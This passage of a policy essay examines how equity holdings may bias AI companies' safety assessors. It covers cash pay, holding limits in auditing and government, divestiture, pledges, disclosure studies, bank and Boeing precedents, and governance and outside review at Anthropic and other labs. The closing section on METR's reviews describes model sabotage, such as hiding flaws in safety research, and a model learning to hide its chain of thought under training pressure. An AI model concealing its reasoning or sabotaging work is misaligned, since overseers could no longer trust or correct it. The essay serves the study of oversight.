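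Another participant answered the costly-signal argument by saying that an assessor should estimate the risk and the company should then take steps it chose in advance. On this view, if the company's response depends on how loyal she seems or how much she has sacrificed, its risk management is already broken. The original objector agreed, but did not expect real companies to work that way. Recent assessments partly support this doubt, since Anthropic interpreted one of its thresholds in the middle of an assessment. The objector still preferred cash to normal equity unless confident that all assessors were incorruptible altruists.

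Other participants suggested more ambitious replacements for equity than cash. One asked why companies shouldn't pay assessors only if they prove a danger, and then with a huge prize. Someone replied that this would exclude people without other income and leave the rest short of money, and so easier to pressure. Danger would also be hard to prove, because a company that heeds a warning and cancels a release may never learn whether the warning was right. Another idea was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI improved the world safely and on a massive scale. Somebody would have to judge whether that had happened, probably years later.

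Deciding whom to pay in cash is difficult because a company would have to define who assesses risk and who makes the final decision. People might hesitate to move into or out of such a role if their pay changed each time. The definition could also miss people who influence the assessment or the release. Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, for example, included general research and infrastructure staff. If only a specialist testing team had been paid in cash, those staff would have kept their shares, as would the executives who approved the release. One participant in the discussion would have preferred that no technical or policy employee at an AI company held equity.

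Replacing equity with cash would be expensive for a large staff but not for a small group. In the 2024 discussion, one participant estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at large AI companies earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. On that estimate, replacing the equity of a thousand people would cost about $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of those employees work on evaluations.

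The sums and the companies are both larger now. Suppose 100 assessors each receive $2 million a year in equity. Replacing it with cash would cost $200 million a year. That is about 0.6 per cent of the $33.2 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes, or about 0.45 per cent of a full year's revenue at the same rate. Extending the offer to 500 people would cost $1 billion, or 3 per cent of the nine-month figure, and extending it to all 5,300 employees would cost $10.6 billion, or nearly a third.

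A company short of cash could also sell the shares it would have granted and pay staff with the proceeds. In *Startup Equity*, the blogger jefftk proposed this for start-ups in general, and expected employees to value their company's stock less than outside investors do, because their jobs already depend on how well the company does. At $83 a share, Anthropic would have to sell about 2.4 million shares, roughly 0.02 per cent of the company, to raise $200 million. This would cost existing shareholders about as much as granting the same shares to staff.

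Matching the growth in the shares would be harder. Anyone paid in cash in February 2026 would have missed the rise in Anthropic's value before the listing. Recruits who expect another rise will want more cash than the shares are worth on the day of the grant. If assessors demanded 50% more, the cost in the example would be $300 million, which the company could still afford. A company that offered too little would tend to lose the candidates who were most optimistic about its shares and might keep those who cared least about money, which might be a good thing when hiring assessors.

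### Why Carlsmith accepted equity

Carlsmith gave his reasons for taking the shares in reply to a challenge from Scholl. He agreed that the conflict was real. It could bias a safety evaluation, and it could give shareholders an interest in decisions that were bad for the world, such as staying in the race to build more powerful AI. He thought refusing the equity would go far towards solving both problems, but that an employee paid only in cash might still avoid causing trouble to protect a salary. The laboratory advisers who took their client's side while on a flat fee suggest that he was right to worry.

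But he would not casually turn down that much money. He could donate much of it, and he thought many people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good it can with its money and time, should be glad that some Anthropic employees had kept their equity. The money would also give him security and let him fund his own projects, help his family and perhaps raise children. He planned to accept it for now, keep thinking and talking to colleagues, and give it up later if his role or his view of the situation changed.

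He was also unsure what the general rule should be. No one would have to take a cut if a company paid its safety staff entirely in cash but kept their total pay level with everyone else's. But if companies changed nothing and safety staff were pressured to refuse equity, those staff would earn far less than the researchers who make models more capable. Strong researchers who care somewhat about safety but also care about money would then tend to choose capabilities work. This is a good argument against relying on individual sacrifice, but not against Scholl's proposal, which would have the company pay in cash what it now pays in shares.

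Cash pay would, however, do little at first to reduce the largest stakes. If Anthropic stopped granting equity to the biologist, she would still hold her 100,000 RSUs. Early employees and executives, whose judgment probably matters most, would also keep their holdings. A company that changed only its new grants could announce that it paid assessors in cash even though their savings would depend on its share price for years.

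### Holding limits in other fields

Several professions therefore limit what people own, however they came to own it. American rules range from complete bans to simple reporting:

| People covered | Rule | What they may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors of listed companies | SEC Rule 2-01 | No direct investment in a client, in any amount |
| Analysts who set or approve a credit rating | SEC Rule 17g-5 | No direct ownership of the rated company's securities |
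| Nuclear regulators | 5 CFR 5801.102 | No securities of companies on an annual list, in any amount |
| Drug regulators | 5 CFR 5501.104 | Nothing in heavily regulated companies for senior staff who file public financial reports; up to $15,000 a company, with further limits, for those who file confidential ones |
| Federal employees in general | 18 U.S.C. 208 | Anything, but they may not work on a matter that affects it; listed securities worth up to $15,000 do not count |
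| Researchers with public health grants | 42 CFR Part 50 | Anything, but they must tell their institution about more than $5,000 in a listed company, counting payments from it, or any stake in an unlisted one |
| Investigators in drug trials | 21 CFR Part 54 | Anything, but the company seeking approval must disclose more than $50,000 in a listed sponsor, or any stake in an unlisted one |

Auditors have the strictest rule, a ban on investing in their clients. The SEC (2021) counts shares, bonds and options, and extends the ban to the auditor's immediate family and what it calls the audit team's chain of command. Someone who inherits a client's shares must dispose of them within 30 days of being able to. Diversified funds are generally allowed, even if they hold some of the client's stock. The rule is meant to keep auditors independent "both in fact and in appearance", because, as the SEC's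 *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) explains, investors who doubt an auditor's independence will get less confidence from the audited accounts. A company could apply this reasoning to its assessors without first settling how much equity biases them.

Federal employees may hold any investments but must recuse themselves from matters where those holdings create a conflict of interest. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) treats options and RSUs as a possible conflict from the day an employee receives them, even before they vest. The $15,000 exemption does not apply to them because they are not yet securities. If the biologist owned ordinary Anthropic shares, the exemption would cover 180 of them at the offering price.

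The US government's Tech Force programme recruits people from technology companies, who take unpaid leave to work in federal agencies for one or two years. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) thought it "unworkable" to make them give up their unvested RSUs. In March, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that the RSUs could generally keep vesting. OPM had asked it to assume that recruits would take no part in anything affecting their own company. Researchers who assess their employer's AI models can't meet that condition, because their job is to work on something that affects their company.

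The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies its ban on owning certain securities to all senior employees, and to other employees with regulatory duties whose positions appear on a list, according to its *Security Ownership Restrictions*. An AI company could do the same, so that staff would know before accepting a post whether they would have to sell their equity. But a written rule is not enough. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Prohibited Security Ownership Process* found the process unclear and ineffective, which increased the risk that covered employees would break the rule.

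All the people in the table are supposed to judge a company from outside. The two medical rules do little about researchers who test their own employer's product. Under 42 CFR Part 50, a scientist at a for-profit company need not report shares in that company, and under 21 CFR Part 54, a drug company only has to identify which investigators are its employees. One explanation is that everyone already knows an employee has an interest, and that the FDA can examine the detailed data itself. Under the auditors' rule, by contrast, an auditor who worked for the client would fail the test even without owning any shares.

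There is little precedent for banning in-house staff from owning their employer's stock. But in-house staff in other industries seldom make the final judgment on whether something endangers the public. AI assessors do work that an auditor or the FDA would do in another industry, which is a reason to hold them to the same standard as outside reviewers until outsiders take over that work.

### Selling the shares

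An assessor who wants to divest, or whose employer requires it, usually cannot do so in one step. Suppose half of the biologist's 100,000 RSUs have vested and none are subject to a lock-up. The table shows what she still has at stake after each step, before tax.

| Step | Loss from a 5% fall in the price | Loss if she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| She does nothing | $415,000 | $4.15 million |
| She sells the vested half | $207,500 | $4.15 million |
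| The company also replaces the unvested half with fixed cash payments on the same dates | None | $4.15 million |
| The company pays that cash at once | None | None |

Replacing an assessor's unvested shares with a fixed sum to be paid later removes her interest in the share price, but she would still lose money if she resigned or lost her job. Paying her immediately solves that problem too, but the company gives up its main means of keeping her. The Office of Government Ethics notes that employers sometimes have to accelerate vesting in this way before an official can divest. A company that converted awards to cash would also need a fair share price, and an assessor with inside knowledge should not choose the conversion date. Using the average price over several past months, under a formula that applied to everyone, would avoid this problem.

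If a lock-up still applies, the company could ask its underwriters to release assessors early. Assessors could instead buy a contract that gains when the shares fall, but lock-up agreements and company policies commonly forbid this. The contract could also more than offset an assessor's losses on her shares, so that she gained from a bad finding. A companion guide from the Office of Government Ethics treats a bet against a company's stock as a conflict of interest, just as it does a holding.

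For most recent employees, tax is a minor obstacle to selling shares. The US taxes RSUs as wages when the employee receives the shares, whether or not they sell, so selling on the same day adds almost no tax. Tax matters far more to early employees who bought shares for almost nothing. Someone in California with $5 million of such shares might owe about 37 per cent in federal and state taxes on a sale, leaving about $3.15 million to invest elsewhere. Waiting would usually only postpone the tax, but a holder who expects the shares to rise will want to keep the whole $5 million invested.

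Federal officials who must sell assets under an ethics rule can obtain a *certificate of divestiture*, which defers the capital gains tax if they reinvest the proceeds within 60 days in Treasury securities or a diversified fund. Employees of private companies have no equivalent, and Congress would have to change the law to give them one. Some investors defer tax by exchanging their shares for a stake in a newly created fund, as Kiplinger's *Popular Capital Gains Tax ETF Strategy Catches Treasury's Attention* describes. That method generally requires a portfolio that is already diversified, so an assessor with shares in only one company would not usually qualify.

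Selling shares can also be a crime, because US law forbids trading on important information that the public does not have, and assessors learn before the market does whether a model has passed a threshold or a release will be delayed. A biologist who found a model dangerous, decided she should no longer own the shares and sold them the same afternoon would look like someone avoiding a loss. Between February and November 2026, Anthropic published assessments or released models so often that an assessor might nearly always have had some relevant inside information.

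The usual answer is a plan under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1. The employee sets the dates and amounts of future sales while she has no inside information, and the sales go ahead whatever she learns later. Since 2023, most employees have had to wait 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, and directors and officers at least 90. An assessor could adopt a plan when she joins, before seeing any results, to sell every share as soon as it vests. She would need to commit to keeping the plan, because otherwise she could cancel the sales when she knew good news was coming.

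In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the owner's assets without telling her what the trust holds. This is less useful than it sounds because she knows what she put in. If it was $8 million of Anthropic stock, she will reasonably assume it is still there until she hears otherwise. Under the federal rules for such trusts, officials remain responsible for conflicts over the original assets until the trustee tells them the trust no longer holds those assets. A trust with instructions to sell everything would work better, and would let someone without inside information choose when to sell. However, unvested awards usually can't go into a trust.

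An assessor who sells Anthropic stock and buys a fund that holds the whole US stock market would still own some Anthropic stock, but not much. If the companies in the fund were worth $70 trillion altogether, Anthropic, at $1.1 trillion, would make up about 1.6 per cent of it. An $8.3 million holding in the fund would then include about $130,000 of Anthropic stock, and a 5 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the biologist about $6,500 instead of $415,000.

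The other companies in an AI fund might also lose value if a safety finding slowed the whole industry. Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* that he already held various AI-related stocks, but that employees with influence over a company's safety decisions can affect the value of that company's equity much more directly. The federal rules also distinguish between broad and narrow funds. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, an energy official with $75,000 in a fund of utility companies cannot rely on the exemption for diversified funds. By the same reasoning, an assessor could hold a fund that covers the whole market but not one that invests only in AI.

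### Donation pledges

Some Anthropic employees have promised part of their equity to charity instead of selling it. According to one of them, the company matches donations of up to half of relatively early employees' equity at three to one, and up to a quarter of later employees' equity at one to one. The employee who denied that equity affected internal advocacy had made a legally binding pledge of half of their equity, the most the company would match, but had not yet had a chance to sell any shares.

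A pledge reduces the donor's own gain, but a donor who cares about the charity still wants the shares to rise, and the match makes the rise worth more. Suppose the biologist joined early and pledges half of her $8.3 million in shares. A 5 per cent fall then costs her $207,500 personally. If the match also moves with the share price, the charity loses $830,000, and the combined loss is two and a half times the $415,000 she would have lost without the pledge.

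How much this matters depends on how she weighs a dollar for the charity against a dollar for herself. Let *H* be the value of her holding, *q* the part she pledges, *m* the company's match for each dollar and *w* the value she puts on a charitable dollar, where a dollar of her own counts as 1. A fall of a fraction *f* then costs her, in her own estimation,

*fH* × [(1 − *q*) + *wq*(1 + *m*)].

Her loss with the pledge is greater than *fH*, her loss without it, whenever *w* is more than 1/(1 + *m*). The pledge therefore increases her interest in the share price if she values a charitable dollar at more than 25 cents of her own money with a three-to-one match, or more than 50 cents with a one-to-one match. The people most likely to pledge are presumably those who value charity highly, so the pledge may strengthen the conflict in the people who make it.

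A researcher who has pledged her equity to charity might also find it easier to excuse a biased judgment. Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2013), in *Self-Serving Altruism?*, found that people cheated more, and seemed to feel less guilty, when others also benefited. Cheating rose further as the number of beneficiaries grew. A biologist who thinks a successful release will pay for malaria nets has a better-sounding reason to interpret an unclear result favorably than one who thinks it will pay for a house.

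The employee with the pledge argued that almost all of their charitable interest in the company's success would exist even if they held no shares, because other Anthropic staff have pledged far more money in total to similar causes. If so, cash pay would not remove the conflict for such an assessor either, since she would still know that causes she believes in stood to receive a great deal of money if the company did well.

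A completed gift is much better than a pledge. If the biologist gives her shares to a charity that sells them immediately, nothing she later writes about a model can change how much the charity receives. Donors also generally avoid capital gains tax on shares they give away, so this is the cheapest way to divest for an early employee who already planned to donate the money. Unvested and locked-up shares are again the difficulty because employees can't transfer them yet.

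### Whether disclosure helps

Publishing who owns what costs less than any of these measures and leaves everyone's pay as it is, but it can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, sent them suggestions. Some advisers were paid more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The experimenters told some estimators that their adviser was paid more for high estimates.

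| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4. The estimators discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the increase, and their average estimate rose by $1.33. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel less of a duty to be fair once they have given a warning.

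Readers of a system card would find it at least as hard to adjust correctly. If the card stated that the assessors held $500 million of the company's shares between them, a legislator could not tell whether to read "very low" risk as "low" or to ignore the risk claim altogether. However, the experiment differs from AI assessment because its advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect and no colleagues reading their advice.

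Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after an adviser revealed a conflict, but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure fell when the information came from someone else, or when people could decide in private. A colleague who reviews the biologist's draft may feel the same pressure if the biologist mentions her shares in the meeting. It would be better for the reviewer to learn about the shares from the company's records and to write comments alone.

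Disclosure works better when people can avoid or remove the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Those who knew they would have to disclose it tended to avoid it, and so gave less biased advice. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, found that disclosure could also reduce bias where it reminded advisers that their clients came first. A rule that assessors must declare their holdings might therefore do the most good at companies that also offer to convert those holdings into cash, because the embarrassment of declaring them gives assessors a reason to accept.

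Most senior US officials file public reports of their assets, some lower-ranking staff file confidential ones, and agency ethics officials review them all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*. An ethics official who finds a problem can tell the employee to sell the asset or stay out of the matter. An AI company already has records of the shares it granted. It could give them to someone who can take an assessor off a decision, and publish in each system card how many of the card's signers held equity and roughly how much.

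## Independent assessment teams inside the company

A company that lets an ethics official remove conflicted assessors from a decision must also decide whom that official reports to. An official who reports to the head of product will find it hard to remove a popular colleague from a launch decision. The same problem arises if the assessors themselves report to the head of product. Merton thought that science controls personal interest through its institutions. The nearest equivalent inside a company is an assessment team whose members the product side cannot reward or fire, and whose budget it cannot cut.

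Suppose the biologist with the pathogen test belongs to such a team. Five arrangements would protect her finding:

- Her reporting line runs to the board, or to an executive who does not build or sell the model.
- Her team has its own budget, including computing time, for which it would otherwise compete with the people preparing the launch. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of future AI systems. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received it.
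- Her bonus and promotion depend on the quality of her assessments and not on sales or release dates.
- Nobody on the product side can dismiss or demote her.
- Her team can stop a release, or at least force whoever overrules it to give written reasons to the board.

Each of these arrangements can fail if the others are missing. Paul Moore, head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, had a senior post and access to the board. He told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board the bank was growing too fast, and that the chief executive had dismissed him and given the risk job to a sales manager. HBOS denied this, citing an inquiry by the accountants KPMG. By the time he testified, Lloyds TSB had rescued the bank from collapse.

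### How banks pay their risk staff

Banks offer the most developed example of how to pay internal assessors. A trader's bonus grows with the profit he books this year, but losses from the same trades may appear years later. If the risk manager who approves his trades draws her bonus from the same profits, refusing a trade can reduce her own bonus. In April 2009 the predecessor of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, published its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*. One principle is that banks should pay risk and control staff "in a manner that is independent of the business areas they oversee". Standards published that September added that banks should judge these staff mainly on the objectives of their own function and pay them enough to attract qualified people.

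European Union law requires banks to follow the principle. It also bars them from removing their head of risk without the approval of the board in its supervisory role, and the head of risk must be able to go to that board directly. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority add that control staff should receive mostly fixed pay. American regulators issued similar guidance in 2010, but it is less binding than the European law.

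The evidence on whether such arrangements reduce risk is encouraging but indirect. Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large American banks between 1995 and 2010. It included the chief risk officer's relative pay, whether that officer was a senior executive, and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored well before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined the reporting line alone and found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board, not the chief executive, had better returns in the crisis. In both studies, caution may have led banks both to choose a strong risk officer and to avoid bad loans.

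Pernell, Jung and Dobbin's *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) followed 157 large banks and found that banks increased their use of newer, riskier derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. One explanation it gives is that traders watched their own risks less closely once somebody else had the job. Engineers at an AI company could likewise stop worrying about a model because they expect the assessment team to catch anything serious.

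None of these studies isolates the effect of the rule governing control staff's pay. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that British banks contributed less to the risk of a general financial crisis after the UK introduced its pay code, but the code changed executives' bonuses at the same time.

### Boeing's certifiers

Boeing is an example of a company whose employees judge safety on the public's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers do much of the checking. Under a program Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose the engineers who acted for the FAA and continued to pay and manage them.

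Those engineers helped to certify the 737 MAX. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and it contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The U.S. House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the engineers acting for the FAA knew of this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

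The committee also obtained a survey that Boeing had run among these engineers in 2016, two years before the first crash. Of those who replied, 39 per cent had perceived potential undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Hindsight cannot have influenced the answers, although people under pressure may have been more inclined to reply. The pressure came from schedules, costs and managers. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Nobody showed that the engineers' own Boeing shares played any part.

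Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each engineer whom a manufacturer of large airliners nominates. Managers who interfere with these engineers face a civil penalty, and the engineers may speak to the FAA directly. An expert panel set up by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit, which gave managers fewer chances to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides who is laid off first.

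AI assessors start with less protection than Boeing's engineers had in 2012. Those engineers owed a duty to a regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft, whereas the findings of a biologist who assesses her employer's AI model go only to the company unless it chooses to share them.

### Who decides at the AI companies

The leading companies all separate the people who test a model from those who approve its release, but the approvers are senior managers.

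| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who weighs the evidence | Internal experts, who draft the risk report and collect criticism from colleagues | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders | Testing staff and internal safety councils |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone he designates | The internal councils |
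| Who stands above them | The board, most of whose members the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects | The board, whose safety committee can review decisions | Alphabet's management and board |
| Rule on assessors' equity in the safety framework | None | None | None |

The OpenAI column follows the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The framework makes the chief executive responsible for both resources and the final decision, so the Safety Advisory Group controls neither its budget nor the release. The board may reverse the chief executive's decision. Since September 2024, OpenAI's safety committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has had the authority to delay a release. The head of the team that runs the tests has an ordinary equity stake in the company. When OpenAI advertised the job at the end of 2025, it offered $555,000 a year plus equity.

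Google publishes more about the separation of testers from developers. Its model cards describe "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the development team writes and runs to inform release decisions. Developers receive the general findings but not the test questions, so they cannot train the model to pass. Google's February 2025 safety framework names several internal councils that may approve the response when a model nears a danger level. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has led one of them.

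Anthropic gives the fullest description of its review process. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's experts send their draft assessment, with their colleagues' criticisms attached, to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The board and the trust receive the decision afterwards. The policy does not specify whom the drafters report to, who sets their pay or who can dismiss them.

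These assessors have some protection. At least 200 employees must receive the complete risk report, so many colleagues could notice if an assessor's finding disappeared from it. Staff can report breaches of the policy to more than one person, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach a member of the board. In March, Anthropic (2026) published a revised procedure that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. But these channels suit complaints that somebody broke a rule, and no rule is broken if the biologist writes "cannot rule out" and her superiors honestly prefer "very low".

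Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. The company announced in October 2024 that he would succeed Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, and does not appear to have named anyone since. Kaplan therefore has a leading role in the science behind the models he is responsible for restraining. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, used the registration statement to report that Kaplan had 242,351,170 shares and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had 240,637,980. At the offering price of $83, each stake was worth about $20 billion before any sales in the offering.

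A 5 per cent fall in the price would cost each of them about $1 billion, roughly 2,400 times the biologist's $415,000. The founders have promised to give most of their wealth away. If Kaplan kept only a fifth of his shares, the same fall would still cost him $200 million, and the causes he supports would lose the rest. Unlike a recent recruit, he could resign and keep nearly all of his disclosed holding, because options and RSUs make up only about 1 per cent of it.

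Both men have recently taken decisions that seem to run against these interests. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November, nine days before trading began, Anthropic amended its registration statement to disclose that it had met its threshold for automated R&D. The company based this on its expectations for future models, although its system card from the previous day had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 itself fell short of the threshold. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that he had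 also paused the general release of new advanced models.

These decisions are evidence that people with a very large financial stake do not always act on it. The evidence is slightly weaker than it seems, because investors can sue over a risk that a prospectus leaves out, so disclosing risks there protects the company, and because OpenAI's leaders wrote on the same day that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model, which makes waiting less of a competitive disadvantage. The more important point for the biologist is that Amodei chose to slow down, and nothing in the policy would have let her team make him do it.

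### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust is the only body in Anthropic's chain whose members are supposed to have no stake. The policy requires explicit approval from both the trust and the board when *marginal risk analysis*, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose the same risk, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Every company in a race can make this argument about the others, so it is easy to abuse, and Anthropic was sensible to add a check on its use.

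As Responsible Scaling Officer, Kaplan makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, so he could largely determine whether his own decision needs the trustees' approval. The board's approval adds less independence than it seems to, because Amodei sits on the board and his sister Daniela, who held about 241 million shares, chairs it. In April the trust gained the right to regular briefings and the power to request an external review of a risk report, so it can act without waiting for Kaplan.

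Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements "designed to insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic". The special shares through which the trust elects directors carried a very small financial claim in 2023, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In the registration statement, Anthropic describes them as having no economic rights. This settles the trust's financial stake but leaves open what the trustees own personally. Senior American officials must publish their personal investments, but Anthropic does not appear to publish the trustees', so outsiders have to rely on the description of them as "financially disinterested".

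Others can also change the terms on which the trustees hold power. According to the 2023 account, a large enough majority of stockholders could override the arrangement, and the required majority would grow over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Since the listing, a company belonging to the seven founders has held 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, apart from the election of the trust's directors. Other employees have a separate class of voting shares for certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the people with the most to lose financially from a delay can overrule the only people meant to have no financial stake in it.

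OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 suggests that decision-makers who hold no equity can still be overridden by employees who do. Four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive for not being consistently candid with the board. Three of the four were outsiders who held no equity. The fourth was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, who within days joined the employees calling for Altman's return. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Many of those employees had been expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. They had other motives too, including loyalty to Altman and anger at directors who barely explained themselves, and the board had not been acting on a safety finding. But the directors had full legal authority and still could not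 uphold their decision against employees with a financial stake in reversing it.

### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, appears to be the only official text that addresses the incentives of AI companies' risk staff. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the whole code, while Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to assign responsibility for severe risks clearly, to give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power, and to have someone such as a head of internal audit assure the board that the process works.

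The provision on incentives comes under the promotion of a "healthy risk culture". One listed sign of such a culture is that risk staff have incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. Other signs include anonymous surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns. The provision covers the right people and the right danger, but it is an example and not a rule. It does not mention equity, and a company could plausibly meet it with a small bonus for thorough testing. It may be most useful as a reason for the European Commission to ask a signatory how it pays its assessors.

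### What a separate reporting line cannot change

Bank regulators require that risk staff's pay not depend on the business they check, but let it depend on the performance of the whole bank. European rules even require larger banks to pay at least half of their senior risk staff's bonuses in shares or similar instruments, much of it deferred for years, so that these staff care about the bank's survival. This does little harm to their independence in a bank with many businesses. Suppose a trading desk accounts for 2 per cent of a bank's value, and refusing one of its trades would cost the desk a tenth of its value. The bank's shares would fall by 0.2 per cent, and a risk manager with $500,000 in shares would lose $1,000.

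An assessor at Anthropic with the same $500,000 holding loses $25,000 if a delayed release cuts the share price by 5 per cent. Anthropic sells versions of one family of models, so the value of her shares depends on the product she checks. Alphabet is more like the bank because it has other businesses, so the banks' approach should work better there.

A separate team would still make other remedies easier. Companies that want to pay assessors in cash have trouble defining who counts as an assessor, and a team with a fixed list of posts would mostly solve that problem. Anthropic could move the biologist into such a team, protect her from dismissal and replace every share she holds. But her report would then go for approval to two people who together held about $40 billion of the company's shares at the offering price.

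## External review and sign-off

People outside a company can have three different powers over its assessment of a model. They can *comment* on it by reading the biologist's report and publishing their views, which lets them point out bad arguments but not check the numbers. They can *repeat* it by running her tests, or better ones, on the same version of the model, and may discover that a week of prompting was not enough. Or they can *withhold approval*, so that the release has to wait until they are satisfied. Only people with this third power can stop two executives with $40 billion in shares from reading a worrying report and releasing the model anyway.

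Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly had the first power. In 2026 they gained some of the second, but none of them has the third.

### A stricter rule for outsiders

Anthropic holds outside reviewers of its risk reports to a much stricter standard than its own staff. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy bars the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them from having a financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers also may not have a relative, partner or housemate there. Anthropic commits to choosing reviewers with reasons to be candid, which rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. For its most capable models, the company promises review by at least one "disinterested external party", using the word in its everyday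 sense rather than Merton's.

The outside review would be a good defence of this difference if it always took place and came before the decision, because it could then correct for the employees' interest. But Anthropic must commission a review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated R&D and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, which is after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees a report.

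It is unclear whether the first condition now holds, because it refers to a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its November disclosure on future models.

The rule also needs updating now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares. A reviewer whose pension is in a fund that tracks the whole stock market may soon own a little of the company, and version 3.4 has no exception for diversified funds like the one auditors have. A more serious gap is that the policy's stated minimum does not mention shares in competitors, although its general ban on conflicts of interest could cover them. A reviewer who owns part of OpenAI might gain from a harsh verdict on Anthropic.

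### METR's reviews of October 2025 and March 2026

METR had reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on *sabotage* before it criticised the staff survey in the company's risk report. Sabotage here means actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as hiding flaws in safety research or leaving weaknesses in code that later models could exploit.

The first report argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received the unredacted draft on 20 August 2025, about three months after Opus 4 went on sale. The team also saw a draft critique by an internal Anthropic group and sample data from the company's tests, and it could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel.

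METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. One of Anthropic's first answers wrongly indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This matters because a model that loses reward for suspicious-looking reasoning may learn to hide it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer could have been wrong without anyone being dishonest, and METR had no power to get it corrected except by asking.

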